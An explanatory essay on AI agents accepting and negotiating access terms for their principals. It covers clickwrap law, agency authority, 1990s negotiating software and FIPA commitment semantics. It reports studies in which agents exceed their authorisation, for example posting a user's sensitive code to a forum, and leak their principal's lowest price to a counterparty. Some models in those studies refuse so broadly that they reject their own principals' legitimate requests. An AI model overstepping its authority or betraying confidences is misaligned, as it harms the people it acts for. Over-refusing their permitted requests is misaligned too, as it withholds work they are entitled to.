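# Can AI agents negotiate access terms for people without binding them unwisely?

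## What it means for an AI agent to accept terms for someone

An AI agent is software built on a language model that acts for someone by, for example, reading web pages, filling in forms, sending messages and making payments. Many of these actions involve a contract. Before a company opens an account, sells a data feed or lets a program query its database, it requires the customer to agree to its access terms. These are the conditions for using the service, and they cover price, duration, data use, automation, liability and disputes. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, who bears the consequences. The counterparty is the other party to the contract, here usually the service offering the terms.

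AI agents already accept terms in ordinary use. The British law firm Cripps, in *Artificial acceptance* (2026), notes that people use AI systems to book appointments and buy goods, that most such tasks require accepting the provider's terms, and that the software may not ask the user first. Some companies still require a human to accept their terms. One is the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026), which in April 2026 began to let coding agents open accounts, start paid subscriptions and register domain names. The payment company Stripe, which designed the arrangement with Cloudflare, limits the agent's spending by default to $100 a month with any one provider. By November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) described customers who send agents to open accounts, make claims and negotiate terms, and advised organisations to turn away unregistered agents.

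How much a person sees of what an agent agrees to depends on how much they delegate. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, distinguishes four levels. At the first, the agent fills a shopping basket and the person confirms. At the second, it renews a subscription by itself within a spending limit. At the third, it books, buys and sometimes signs under an authority that outsiders can verify. At the fourth, it chains such steps across several services. From the second level on, an agent can accept terms that no human has looked at.

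### What access terms contain

Online services mostly get agreement through clickwrap, where customers accept by an explicit act such as ticking a box or pressing "I agree". Under the looser browsewrap form, continued use of the site counts as acceptance. Cripps explains that in both cases the terms can bind customers who have not read them, if the seller gave them a fair chance to see the terms.

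The terms for Google's Maps Platform, through which software developers buy map data, are a good example. They take effect when someone clicks to accept them, and that person warrants that they have "full legal authority to bind Customer" and have read and understood the agreement. The table pairs the main kinds of access term with their counterparts in Google's document.

| Term | Usual status | In Google's map terms |
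|---|---|---|
| Price | Sometimes bargained over | Some services are free up to a threshold, with fees for use beyond it |
| Volume | Sometimes bargained over | Any spending commitment sits in a separate order form |
| Duration | Sometimes bargained over | The customer may leave on 30 days' notice, subject to commitments in the order form |
| Data use | Take it or leave it | Google may keep search terms, IP addresses and coordinates to improve its products |
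| Permitted use | Take it or leave it | No scraping, no caching beyond listed exceptions, no use of map content to train AI models |
| Renewal and changes | Take it or leave it | Google may change prices and terms; continued use after a material change counts as consent |
| Liability and indemnity | Take it or leave it | Most damages stop at the last 12 months' fees; the customer covers third-party claims that arise from its breaches |
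| Disputes | Take it or leave it | For most customers, California law and the courts of Santa Clara County |

Even on price, customers can often only choose among posted plans, and only larger buyers get their own order form. Customers must accept or reject the other terms as a whole, and going elsewhere helps little where rivals use the same clauses. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) annotates the consumer terms of six generative AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, as they stood in November 2025. All six providers reserved the right to change the service without notice, gave no assurance of quality, and made the user liable for both inputs and outputs. Five claimed the right to train models on both unless the user opted out. Arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, are nearly as uniform in American consumer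 contracts. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) cites an estimate that they cover more than 60% of online sales in the United States, and counts 81 Fortune 100 companies that use them with consumers.

Some clauses cost money directly. In *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them*, Tsai, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) collected 1.9 million terms from 8,979 English-language shopping sites and had a language model flag those that put the buyer at an unfair financial disadvantage. They sorted the results into 22 types, such as cancellation fees, refunds in coupons, and free trials that turn into a yearly plan. The model flagged only about 0.5% of terms, but 42% of the popular sites had at least one flagged term. Both figures are rough, because the model wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless terms in testing.

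Most people accept terms of service without reading them carefully. *Demo* (2025), which presents a tool for answering questions about such terms, cites research in which 86% of users spent less than a minute reading and 93% accepted terms that contained deliberately unreasonable clauses. An agent that accepts terms blindly is therefore no worse than most people, though it can do so far more often. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* agrees with the legal scholars Kar and Yu that most terms of service are "pseudo-contract" and that courts should not treat them as binding. Courts do enforce them, however. In *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot*, as reported by the law firm Proskauer, fraudsters had led a man to a cryptocurrency machine. A federal court in Indiana held in February 2026 that he had accepted the operator's clickwrap terms on the machine's screen,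 and sent his claim to arbitration.

### Authority to accept

Agency law covers cases where one person (the agent) makes contracts for another (the principal). Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the standard American statement of that law, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act as it does. Since "reasonable belief" is hard to establish for software, the useful part of this idea for AI agents is what the principal has in fact permitted.

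Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that an agent may act for the principal and that belief is traceable to the principal's own conduct. Suppose a bar owner has let a manager order stock for years, then privately forbids orders above $500. A distributor who doesn't know about the limit can hold the bar to a $900 order. Stern and Greenwood also use a bar manager to explain the doctrine in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, but their manager assures the distributor herself that she has authority. Under the Restatement's definition, her word alone would not be enough, because the distributor's belief has to rest on something the owner did.

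A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called ratification. DeMott's *Ratification* describes it as a one-sided expression of assent that binds the principal as if the agent had had actual authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires a conscious and affirmative decision to approve, made with full knowledge of the relevant events. A firm that pays a first invoice without knowing about a 12-month minimum would struggle to meet that standard.

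These rules assume that the agent is a person, which software legally is not. Cripps treats the AI system as a tool of its user, who is bound by whatever terms it accepts because the merchant cannot know whether a human or a program accepted them. Rida, writing about European law, holds that an acceptance beyond the agent's granted authority does not bind the principal unless the agent had apparent authority. Stern and Greenwood raise the possibility that the legal agent is the company operating the software, which might then owe the customer a duty of loyalty. These views differ on what happens when an AI agent disobeys its instructions, and statutes and rulings on contracts made by software also bear on that situation.

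### Unwise binding and its three routes

A legally sound acceptance can still be unwise. An unwise binding is a commitment that the principal would have refused if they had known the terms and the alternatives, whether or not the agent had authority to make it. The test considers only what was knowable at the time of the deal. A subscription that an informed principal would have chosen is therefore not an unwise binding, even if bad luck, such as a failed project, later makes it useless.

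The definition depends on the reservation value, the worst deal that a party would still prefer to no deal. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the example of a woman who asks $15,000 for her used car and tells her agent that she would accept no less than $12,000. She would rather keep the car than sell it for less than her true minimum. A commitment worse than the reservation value is always unwise, and one that is only slightly better may also be unwise if a better offer was available.

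An agent can bind its principal unwisely by exceeding its authority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks in a simulated working environment and ran four models on each task under several configurations. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's sensitive code there in a reply. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the configuration. More reasoning effort made almost no difference. Ordinary pressures in the task caused agents to overstep more often than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6% in matched pairs). Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6%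 for those that did not, but this is a correlation and those runs may differ in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues show that current models, on their own, do not reliably treat an instruction as a limit. They also infer that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one overstep. That inference is too strong, because they built their tasks from cases in which an agent had already gone wrong and deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible. Few of the oversteps they describe involve entering a contract.

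An agent can follow an instruction correctly and still accept unwanted terms because the instruction was incomplete. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The consumer has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it. A non-refundable fare or an automatic renewal can fit the budget even though the traveller would have refused it. Instructions in everyday language leave such gaps because people state the limit that comes to mind and assume the rest. It is also hard to establish afterwards what the person authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Signed mandates, which are digital records of what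 an agent may agree to, are one attempt to supply the missing evidence.

The counterparty may also exploit the agent. In Li and Shi's car sale example, a buyer asks the seller's agent for the lowest price the seller would take, and the agent tells him it is $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash, take it or leave it, and the agent agrees, adding that the seller seems motivated. Li and Shi tested 13 models on conversations of this kind. The nine best performers revealed something they should have withheld in 12% of runs on the main set of test items and 18% on newer items, even though two of the three test conditions included instructions to be loyal. Three other models leaked very little, but they did so by refusing so broadly that they rejected legitimate requests from their own principals.

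A counterparty can also exploit an agent through the terms alone. Tsai and colleagues found a site that offered a "free" smartwatch for the cost of shipping. Its terms enrolled every buyer in a fitness app at $86 a month, which the payment page did not mention. An agent that checked only the price at checkout would have signed its principal up for the subscription.

### An illustration: three months of map data

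In this invented example, a firm needs map data for three months. The data are worth $70 a month to the firm, or $210 in all, and it tells its AI agent to pay no more than $50 a month. The agent finds two offers.

| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $40 | $55 |
| Minimum period | 12 months | None, cancel at any time |
| Total paid | $480 | $165 |
| Value to the firm | $210 | $210 |
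| Result | Loss of $270 | Gain of $45 |
| Within the $50 cap? | Yes | No |

The $50 cap permits A and forbids B. For a monthly price *p* and a minimum period of *m* months, the firm gains 210 − *p* × max(3, *m*) dollars. It benefits from any price below $70 if there is no minimum, but only from a price below $17.50 if the minimum is 12 months. The firm's reservation value therefore depends on duration, and the cap matches neither figure.

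If the agent takes A, it stays within its actual authority but binds the firm unwisely because the instruction was badly specified. If it takes B, it disobeys, but the firm would have wanted the deal and can ratify it. Now suppose the firm raises the cap to $70, and the seller of B coaxes that number out of the agent and asks for $69. The firm would still gain $3, but it would have refused had it known that $55 was available. This is also an unwise binding, caused by exploitation.

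The early cases cover the negotiating software of the 1990s, two standards efforts, and a court ruling on contracts made by software. The later ones, on language-model agents, cover bargaining experiments, new protocols for authority and terms, and a lawsuit over whether a service must accept a user's agent. A comparison at the end covers which reasons for the earlier failures still apply.

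## Kasbah and the negotiating software of the 1990s

Software that makes deals for people is older than language models. In the mid-1990s, the MIT Media Lab built Kasbah, a website where people created software agents to buy and sell goods for them. Chavez and Maes described the first version in *Kasbah* (1996), taking classified advertisements as their starting point. Other sites already helped people find adverts, but buyers and sellers still had to negotiate the price themselves, so Kasbah's agents did that for them.

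The agents followed their owners' settings and used no machine learning. A seller filled in a form with a description of the item, a desired price, a lowest acceptable price, a deadline, and one of three curves for lowering the price (linear, quadratic or cubic). The agent opened at the desired price and moved down the curve until it reached the lowest acceptable price at the deadline. Buying agents did the reverse, raising their offers towards a highest acceptable price. Owners could ask to approve each deal before it became final, and change the prices and the deadline at any time.

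If the owner filled in the form truthfully, the limit price was the owner's reservation value. A Kasbah agent could not go past that limit, so it never agreed to a price that its owner had ruled out. It could still make a poor deal within the limit, or one that the owner could not pay for, and both happened when people tried the system.

### Trials with people

In a first test, users traded playing cards for play money and tried to build the best poker hand. They enjoyed it, but complained that their agents did "dumb" things, such as accepting an offer when a better one was available. The agents took the first offer that met their current price without comparing it with others. Many users also wanted the agent to choose the desired price itself by looking at similar items.

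Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues describe a larger trial in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* (1997). On 30 October 1996 the Media Lab gave 171 visitors at a symposium three objects each and 50 "bits" of play money. Visitors could buy a bottle of wine for 70 bits at the end of the day, which gave the money some value. For six hours they used 20 kiosks to create agents that traded nine kinds of goods, including mugs, cameras and boxes of chocolates. If one agent offered a price and the other accepted, both owners were bound by the deal. A pager message then directed them to a desk to exchange the goods.

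Of 625 agents, 510 made a deal. That 82% rate overstates the software's success, because staff added agents just before closing time to distribute leftover goods, and anyone with fewer than 70 bits had a reason to spend them all before they became worthless. Owners steered their agents heavily, with an average of 6.5 changes or deletions each. When someone spread a rumour that everybody would get a free watch, the agents had no way to take in such news, but buyers rushed to lower their agents' prices. The price of watches collapsed until the organisers denied the rumour.

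Some visitors bought more than they could pay for. A few misunderstood how their agents bargained, and others could not sell fast enough or assumed they had credit. The design made this easy because each agent had its own limit and no record of what the others had spent. A visitor with 50 bits and three buying agents, each allowed to pay 40, could be unwisely bound to pay 120 even though each purchase was within its limit. Chavez and colleagues considered linking agents so that a purchase by one would stop the others, but left this out because it would have taken too long to teach.

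They also made the agents simpler than first designed, after early tests suggested that people disliked leaving a purchase to an unpredictable program. They concluded that users' trust limited such agents more than AI technology did. The card players, however, had asked for smarter agents. The two findings are compatible if people want sensible results from a method they can follow, but neither trial measured trust directly.

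The next version used real goods and real money. *Kasbah@MIT* (Smith, 1998) describes a marketplace for used books and music that opened to the whole MIT community in February 1998. Although 719 people joined, they completed so few transactions that Smith calls the results "quantitatively inconclusive". Most items did not sell, as with ordinary classified adverts. The server was also so slow that, with several hundred agents running, two of them needed several minutes to close a deal.

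In this version, the agent had to ask its owner before making a deal. At the symposium, users had picked items from a fixed list, so an agent could not confuse a mug with a camera. At MIT, users typed in titles, and the software treated two titles as the same if they matched by more than 66%. Smith's example of a possible mix-up is "physics" and "psychics". The agent could therefore act alone on price, but it needed its owner's approval to avoid buying the wrong item. Smith also told users, in a long disclaimer, that they were responsible for deals that went bad.

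### Protocol, issues and decision model

Other researchers were building agents for more complicated bargains. *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) divides the subject into three parts: the protocol, the negotiation object (the issues to be settled) and each agent's decision model. The table applies this division to Kasbah and to the clickwrap terms of a typical web service.

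| Part | Kasbah at the symposium | Clickwrap terms |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol: who may send which message, and when | An agent may ask another's current price or make a binding offer, which the other accepts or rejects | The service publishes its terms; the customer accepts or leaves |
| Negotiation object: the issues to be settled | Price | Price, duration, data use, liability, disputes and others, already filled in |
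| Decision model: how a party chooses what to offer and accept | A concession curve that ends at the limit price | The customer decides whether to accept; the service makes no further decision |

Jennings and colleagues treat the take-it-or-leave-it offer as the simplest form of negotiation. In richer protocols, the parties can change the values of the issues, or add and remove issues, as when a car dealer includes a year's insurance to close a sale. Simply accepting or rejecting offers is inefficient because the side that made the offer doesn't learn why the other refused or how close they were to agreeing. A reply such as "the price is fine but delivery is too late" narrows the search for acceptable terms.

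They compare three ways to build the decision model. With game theory, designers can prove that a protocol has good properties, but they usually have to assume that agents can compute the best strategy and know the range of possible deals. Argumentation lets agents give reasons, threats and promises as well as offers, but requires much more computation. Heuristic methods, such as Kasbah's curves, use rules of thumb that find good deals without guaranteeing the best one.

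### How a concession curve works

In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), Faratin, Sierra and Jennings gave a general formula for such curves. They designed their agents for British Telecom, where departments and outside suppliers had to agree on services such as credit checks, site surveys and network designs. The contracts had fields for price, duration, volume of use and the penalty for a violation, so they resemble access terms much more than Kasbah's single price does.

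For one issue, such as price, a buyer sets a range from *min* to *max*. At time *t* the buyer's agent offers

offer(*t*) = *min* + α(*t*) × (*max* − *min*)

where

α(*t*) = κ + (1 − κ) × (*t* / *t*max)^(1/β)

Here *t*max is the deadline, κ is the share of the range that the agent concedes in its first offer, and β sets the shape of the curve. A seller's agent uses 1 − α(*t*) in place of α(*t*), so its price falls from the top of its range to the bottom. If β is below 1, the agent barely moves until the deadline is near, a style known as Boulware. If β is above 1, it concedes early. Kasbah's linear, quadratic and cubic curves are the cases where κ is 0 and β is 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Even Kasbah's "anxious" setting, which used the linear curve, therefore conceded at a steady rate rather than early.

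Suppose a buyer's agent may offer between $30 and $70 a month, has ten rounds, and starts at $30 (κ = 0).

| Round | β = 0.2 (Boulware) | β = 1 (linear) | β = 5 (conceder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| 1 | $30.00 | $34.00 | $55.24 |
| 5 | $31.25 | $50.00 | $64.82 |
| 9 | $53.62 | $66.00 | $69.17 |
| 10 | $70.00 | $70.00 | $70.00 |

All three columns end at $70. A seller who turns down every offer until round ten gets the buyer's limit price, whatever the value of β. But the seller needs to know which round is the last. Offers of $30, $34 and $38 could equally come from a linear agent that will stop at $70 in round ten or one that will stop at $50 in round five.

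Smith considered the objection that a counterparty could wait, but thought this unlikely because the other side would not know the agent's deadline, limit price or curve, and often not its opening price either. This defence is weaker when deadlines are predictable, as they were at the 1996 symposium, where every agent had the same 5 p.m. deadline.

In a log printed by Chavez and Maes, an agent selling an ace of spades was set to lower its price linearly from 100 to a limit of 50 by its deadline. Whenever a buyer's agent asked its price, it answered truthfully, quoting 100, 96, 91, 87 and 83 at intervals of about 19 seconds. The price had fallen by 17 in 76 seconds, and the deadline came 225 seconds after the first quote. The agent never stated its limit, but anyone who knew the deadline could calculate it from the quotes as 100 − 17 × 225/76, or about 50.

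The card sold for 79 after about a minute and a half. The buyer could not have held out for 50, because a second agent was also bidding and raising its offers from 50 towards 85. Based on the settings in the log, the second agent's offer would have met the seller's price at about 71, 37 seconds later. The first buyer could have saved roughly 8 by waiting until just before that point, but would have lost the card by waiting longer. Competition protected the seller more than secrecy did. An agent that needs access to a service with no close rival lacks that protection, and a service that negotiates with the same software thousands of times can learn the software's usual bidding curve and deadline.

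Faratin and colleagues offered a partial remedy with tactics that copy the other side. If an agent concedes only as much as its opponent has just conceded, a stubborn seller gains nothing by waiting. But two such agents may never reach a deal, so this suits a principal who can do without one. Faratin and colleagues also let an agent combine tactics, for example by imitating at first and giving more weight to the deadline as it approached.

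### Levelled commitment contracts

Once Kasbah's agents had agreed at the symposium, neither owner had a right to withdraw if a better offer appeared. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) proposed a levelled commitment contract, which lets either side withdraw for any reason by paying the other a penalty set in advance. Another solution is to list possible events in the contract and make its terms depend on them, but they give three reasons why this works badly for software. The principal may not know all the events that matter, the list grows very quickly when events interact, and a party that alone observes an event may lie about it.

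In one of their examples, a buyer agrees to pay a provider 52.5. The buyer can withdraw by paying 30, and the provider by paying 20. Each then receives one outside offer, which the other cannot see. The buyer's alternative price is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the provider's alternative income anywhere from 0 to 110. The provider must decide first whether to withdraw.

A provider who ignored the buyer's likely behaviour would withdraw for any outside offer above 72.5, since that offer minus the penalty of 20 would be more than 52.5. A calculating provider would withdraw only for a higher offer, because the buyer might withdraw instead. The provider could then take the outside offer without paying a penalty, and would collect 30 from the buyer.

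Let *x* be the provider's outside offer, *r* the contract price, *b* the provider's penalty, *a* the buyer's penalty and *p* the probability that the buyer withdraws. Withdrawing gives the provider *x* − *b*. Staying gives *p*(*x* + *a*) + (1 − *p*)*r* on average. The provider therefore gains by withdrawing only if

*x* > *r* + (*b* + *pa*) / (1 − *p*)

The buyer withdraws if the outside price plus 30 is below 52.5, which has a probability of 22.5%. The formula then gives a threshold of about 87. If the provider's outside offer is between 72.5 and 87, it keeps a contract that it would have left if it had been sure the buyer would stay.

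Both sides still benefit from the contract despite the holding out. Without one, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the provider expects to earn 55, so no fully binding price would satisfy both. With the levelled contract, the buyer's expected cost falls to about 45.8 and the provider's expected income rises to about 61.7. The result assumes that both know the odds of each outside offer and care only about averages. It also depends on the penalties, since badly chosen ones leave one side worse off than it would be with no contract.

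A known exit price limits how much a principal can lose when the agent accepts a bad offer. In the map-data example, the 12-month offer would have been profitable if the firm could have left after three months for less than $90. Sandholm and Lesser also point out that an agent could make an offer based on a rough valuation, check the valuation more carefully afterwards, and withdraw if the contract no longer looked worthwhile. However, the penalties have to bind both sides, because a service that can change its own terms at will can already escape the contract without paying.

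### What these systems took for granted

These systems began with a list of issues that both sides understood. Smith limited Kasbah@MIT to books and music because two people might describe any other item in completely different ways. The fields in Faratin and colleagues' contracts came from British Telecom's existing paperwork. Web services write their terms in prose, and an agent with fields only for price and duration could not record that a "free" smartwatch comes with a fitness subscription.

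The software also needed preferences expressed as numbers. Faratin and colleagues scored each issue, weighted the scores and added them up. They could include qualities such as the standard of a service only after someone had scored each level. Jennings and colleagues concede that people find it extremely hard to state their preferences consistently, and that the method suits cases like buying a particular CD as cheaply as possible. Few customers could say how large a discount would make up for an arbitration clause. Even for numerical terms, a separate range for each is not enough when one limit depends on another, as in the map-data example.

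Kasbah's agents also met in a shared marketplace, where one server matched buyers with sellers, gave every agent its turn and made them all use the same few messages. Web services have no common operator, and some block software agents entirely. Smith reports that online music shops blocked BargainFinder, Andersen Consulting's program for comparing CD prices, because few companies wanted customers to judge them on price alone.

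A limit price needs much less than this. It works even when the seller won't bargain, and it was already in commercial use. Smith describes "bid agents" that automatically raised a user's bid up to a maximum on the auction sites eBay and Onsale. For anything more than a price limit, Jennings and colleagues found "virtually no work on how a user can instruct an agent" to negotiate. They wanted instructions to cover the agent's general attitude, how far it could act alone and which terms it could vary, so that users could be sure it would stay within its "negotiation mandate". Kasbah needed only a short form because its agents could do little except change a price.

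## FIPA's agent language and the meaning of a commitment

Agents from different companies need a shared language when they have no common server like Kasbah's. An agent communication language specifies which types of message agents may send and what each type means. The meaning matters most when an agent replies "accepted", because it determines whether the agent's principal now owes anything.

The first agent language to spread beyond a single project was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which grew out of a US defence research programme. A KQML message has a label for the type of act, separate from the content. To state that it is raining, an agent sends "raining" under the label "tell". But research groups interpreted the labels differently, and the language split into dialects that other groups' agents could not understand.

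The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a Geneva-registered non-profit association of companies and universities, tried to prevent this with formal definitions. Its library of communicative acts (FIPA, 2002) defines 22 message types. Some are general, such as "inform", "request" and "refuse". Four are for bargaining: "cfp" (a call for proposals), "propose", "accept-proposal" and "reject-proposal". A message can also name the vocabulary its content uses, which FIPA calls an ontology.

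### A contract-net exchange

FIPA also standardised whole exchanges, such as the contract net, in which an agent invites others to bid for a task. FIPA (2002) adapted it from an older design by Smith and Davis. The library's examples concern a fruit market, and extending them slightly shows how the exchange runs.

A buyer needs 50 boxes of plums. The buyer's agent sends a "cfp" message to four sellers, with a reply deadline and the condition that the price must be below $10. One seller answers with a "propose" message at $5, another proposes $7, a third sends "refuse", and the fourth never replies. Because there is a deadline, the agent doesn't wait indefinitely for the fourth seller, and it automatically rejects late proposals. It then sends "accept-proposal" to the $5 seller and "reject-proposal" to the $7 seller. The chosen seller delivers the plums and reports this with "inform-done",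 or sends "failure" if it cannot deliver.

Under the contract-net standard, the seller is committed to performing the task once the buyer accepts its proposal. The standard has no matching rule that commits the buyer to pay. It is also vague about withdrawal. The buyer may send "cancel" at any point, and the two sides should then end the exchange "in a manner acceptable to both". FIPA expressly leaves others to work out the effects of cancelling an action.

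The call for proposals has two weaknesses for the principal. Any seller who reads "below $10" learns the buyer's limit, and only the fear of being undercut gives that seller a reason to bid $5. FIPA's formal definition of the call also covers only proposals with one open value, such as the price, but an agent shopping for map data needs to ask about the monthly price and the minimum period together.

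### Meaning as belief and intention

FIPA defined each message by what the sender believes and intends. The basic case is "inform". When agent *i* informs agent *j* that φ is true, the definition has two parts:

Precondition: B*i* φ ∧ ¬B*i*(Bif*j* φ ∨ Uif*j* φ)

Intended effect: B*j* φ

B*i* φ means that *i* believes φ. Bif*j* φ means that *j* believes either φ or its opposite, and Uif*j* φ means that *j* leans towards one of them without being sure. So *i* must believe φ and must not think that *j* already has a view on it, and *i* sends the message to get *j* to believe φ.

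The bargaining messages are special cases of "inform". Acceptance, for instance, is

accept-proposal(*j*, act, φ) = inform(*j*, I*i* Done(act, φ))

where I*i* means that *i* intends something. The buyer's agent tells the seller that it intends the seller to deliver once condition φ holds. With "propose", a seller's agent announces that it will intend to deliver as soon as the buyer wants it to and the condition is met. Both are reports about a state of mind. The formulas contain no duty to deliver or to pay, so the commitment that FIPA describes in the prose of the contract-net standard is missing from the logic. "Cancel" has the same basis, since its sender merely reports that it no longer has the intention. A customer who loses interest in a 12-month subscription still owes the money.

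The definitions also require sincerity. In a footnote, FIPA acknowledges that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, and puts such cases outside the specification. An agent can still keep a secret by sending "refuse" when someone asks for it. But a seller's agent that calls $60 its lowest price when it would take $50 breaks the standard, and such bluffs are common in bargaining.

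### Singh's objection

In 1998 Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected that nobody outside an agent can check what it believes or intends. If a seller's agent wrongly tells a buyer that no cheaper plan exists, it has broken FIPA's rule only if it did not believe the statement. The buyer can show that the statement was false, but not that the agent disbelieved it. Inspecting the program would not settle the matter, because, as Singh argued in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, the available theories could not determine an agent's beliefs uniquely even from the full details of its construction. So when a deal goes wrong, nobody can establish which side broke the standard.

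FIPA's own documents support him. The library requires agents that claim to conform to follow the formal definitions, but it also states that FIPA has no way to test whether they do.

Singh also found the definitions too strict for ordinary business. Companies routinely repeat an agreed price to close a deal. An agent that did so with "inform" would violate the precondition because it would believe the other side already knew the price.

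FIPA took most of its logic from a France Télécom language for cooperative dialogue systems, in which a program helps a user and neither has a reason to deceive the other. The logic's assumptions are reasonable in that setting, and Singh accepted that beliefs and intentions can help designers build an agent. But he objected to using them as a public standard between parties with different interests.

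He proposed starting from convention instead. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever they meant by it. Pressing "submit" on a shopping site likewise authorises a charge to the buyer's card. Clickwrap agreements work the same way, and the law of apparent authority also looks at outward conduct rather than private intentions.

Other specialists came to share this view. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011) brought together nine researchers, including Singh. They disagreed about much, but agreed that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for open systems, that meaning in those systems has to rest on social facts, and that commitment is an important concept for expressing that meaning.

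### Commitments and what can happen to them

A commitment in this sense is a relation between two parties, written

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition comes true. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a later review of the idea, uses "antecedent" and "consequent" for the last two items. An offer to sell plums for $5 becomes C(seller, buyer, buyer accepts the terms, seller delivers the plums). The parties can change a commitment, and so can events:

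| Step | Who or what causes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | The commitment begins |
| Detach | The condition comes true | The debtor now owes the result outright |
| Discharge | The result comes true | The debtor has done its part |
| Cancel | The debtor | The debtor withdraws |
| Release | The creditor | The creditor lets the debtor off |
| Delegate | The debtor | Someone else becomes the debtor |
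| Assign | The creditor | Someone else becomes the creditor |

A debtor violates a detached commitment by failing to discharge it. Under Singh's test, the parties have complied if no detached commitment remains undischarged when the exchange ends. Anyone who can see the messages and deliveries can apply this test. A debtor can cancel a commitment, but further commitments can restrict cancellation, for example by attaching a penalty like those in Sandholm and Lesser's contracts.

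The debtor of a commitment need not intend to perform it. Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a 100-seat aircraft. The airline is committed to every ticket holder, though it cannot plan to board them all and expects some not to turn up. If more than 100 people arrive, it breaks some of its commitments and pays compensation.

The parties need a common understanding of which messages create commitments. A broker's quote to a share trader is only the price of the last known trade, but a merchant's quote to a customer can be an offer, which might stay open for 30 days between businesses or for a minute on an airline's site. An agent that confuses the two could believe it has secured a price when it hasn't.

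### Offer A as a set of commitments

In the map-data example, offer A costs $40 a month for at least 12 months. The seller's side is one commitment:

C(seller, firm, firm accepts the terms, seller supplies data for 12 months)

The firm's side is easiest to write as 12 commitments, one for each month *k* from 1 to 12:

C(firm, seller, seller supplies data in month *k*, firm pays $40 for month *k*)

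| Event | Seller's commitment | Firm's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| The firm tells its agent to pay up to $50 a month | None | None to the seller |
| The seller posts offer A | Created | None |
| The agent accepts for the firm | Detached | All 12 created: the firm becomes bound |
| The seller supplies the first month's data | Still running | The first is detached: $40 is due |
| The firm pays | Still running | The first is discharged |
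| The firm's project ends after month 3, and the seller supplies month 4 | Still running | The fourth is detached: another $40 is due |

The firm becomes bound at the third step, before it has received or paid for anything. The firm, not its software, is the debtor. Singh allows another agent's message to make a party a debtor if an earlier communication from that party supports it. Here, that communication is the instruction to pay up to $50. If the agent had accepted a price of $60, the instruction would not have covered it, and whether the seller could still hold the firm to the deal would depend on the law of authority, not on the notation.

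The table also shows why the firm still owes payments after the project ends. It owes each payment if the seller supplies the data, even if it doesn't use them. After month 3 the firm can ask the seller for a release, find another company to take over the payments, or break the contract. Offer B adds one condition. The firm owes $55 for a month only if it has not cancelled before that month begins, so it can stop further payments by itself.

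If the firm pays all 12 instalments, it passes Singh's compliance test but still makes a loss. Commitments record what each side has promised, and Singh deliberately keeps private goals and policies out of them, so they cannot show on their own whether a promise was wise. They can still help an agent judge this before it accepts, because the agent can add up the payments that acceptance would create and compare the total with what the data are worth to the firm.

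Some difficulties remain even with public definitions. In a joint paper with colleagues, Chopra points out that messages can cross. A customer may conclude from the messages it has seen that a merchant is committed, while the merchant concludes the opposite from its own. This could happen if a seller withdrew offer A while the acceptance was in transit. Chopra also leaves open whether commitments can express a full business contract, with its clauses on auditing, compensation and disputes. Jones and Artikis, two other contributors, doubt that commitment is a sufficient basis for meaning.

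### Why FIPA's language did not spread

FIPA's standards were used in research but never became a common language for the open web. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) mainly blames the agents of the time, which lacked the general reasoning needed for applications valuable enough to justify adopting a complex standard. Others blame definitions that nobody could check, the work that shared vocabularies required, or the engineering effort.

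There is good evidence that FIPA's definitions were defective, but much less evidence that the defect kept users away. Programmers could ignore the logic and implement only the order of the messages. Work on commitments also offered a fix, yet Chopra and colleagues describe their field's impact as "somewhat muted". If the main obstacle had been that the meaning of messages couldn't be checked, the fix should have attracted more users.

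The case about vocabularies is stronger. A FIPA message can name an ontology, but Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* that this field is only a label. Two agents with different vocabularies had no procedure for reconciling them, so someone had to write a formal vocabulary for each trade and persuade both sides to use it. Petrova and colleagues report that the Semantic Web, a later project to annotate web pages for machines, met the same problem. Kasbah@MIT avoided it only by limiting itself to books and music. The experiences of these projects are consistent, though none of them measured the effort involved.

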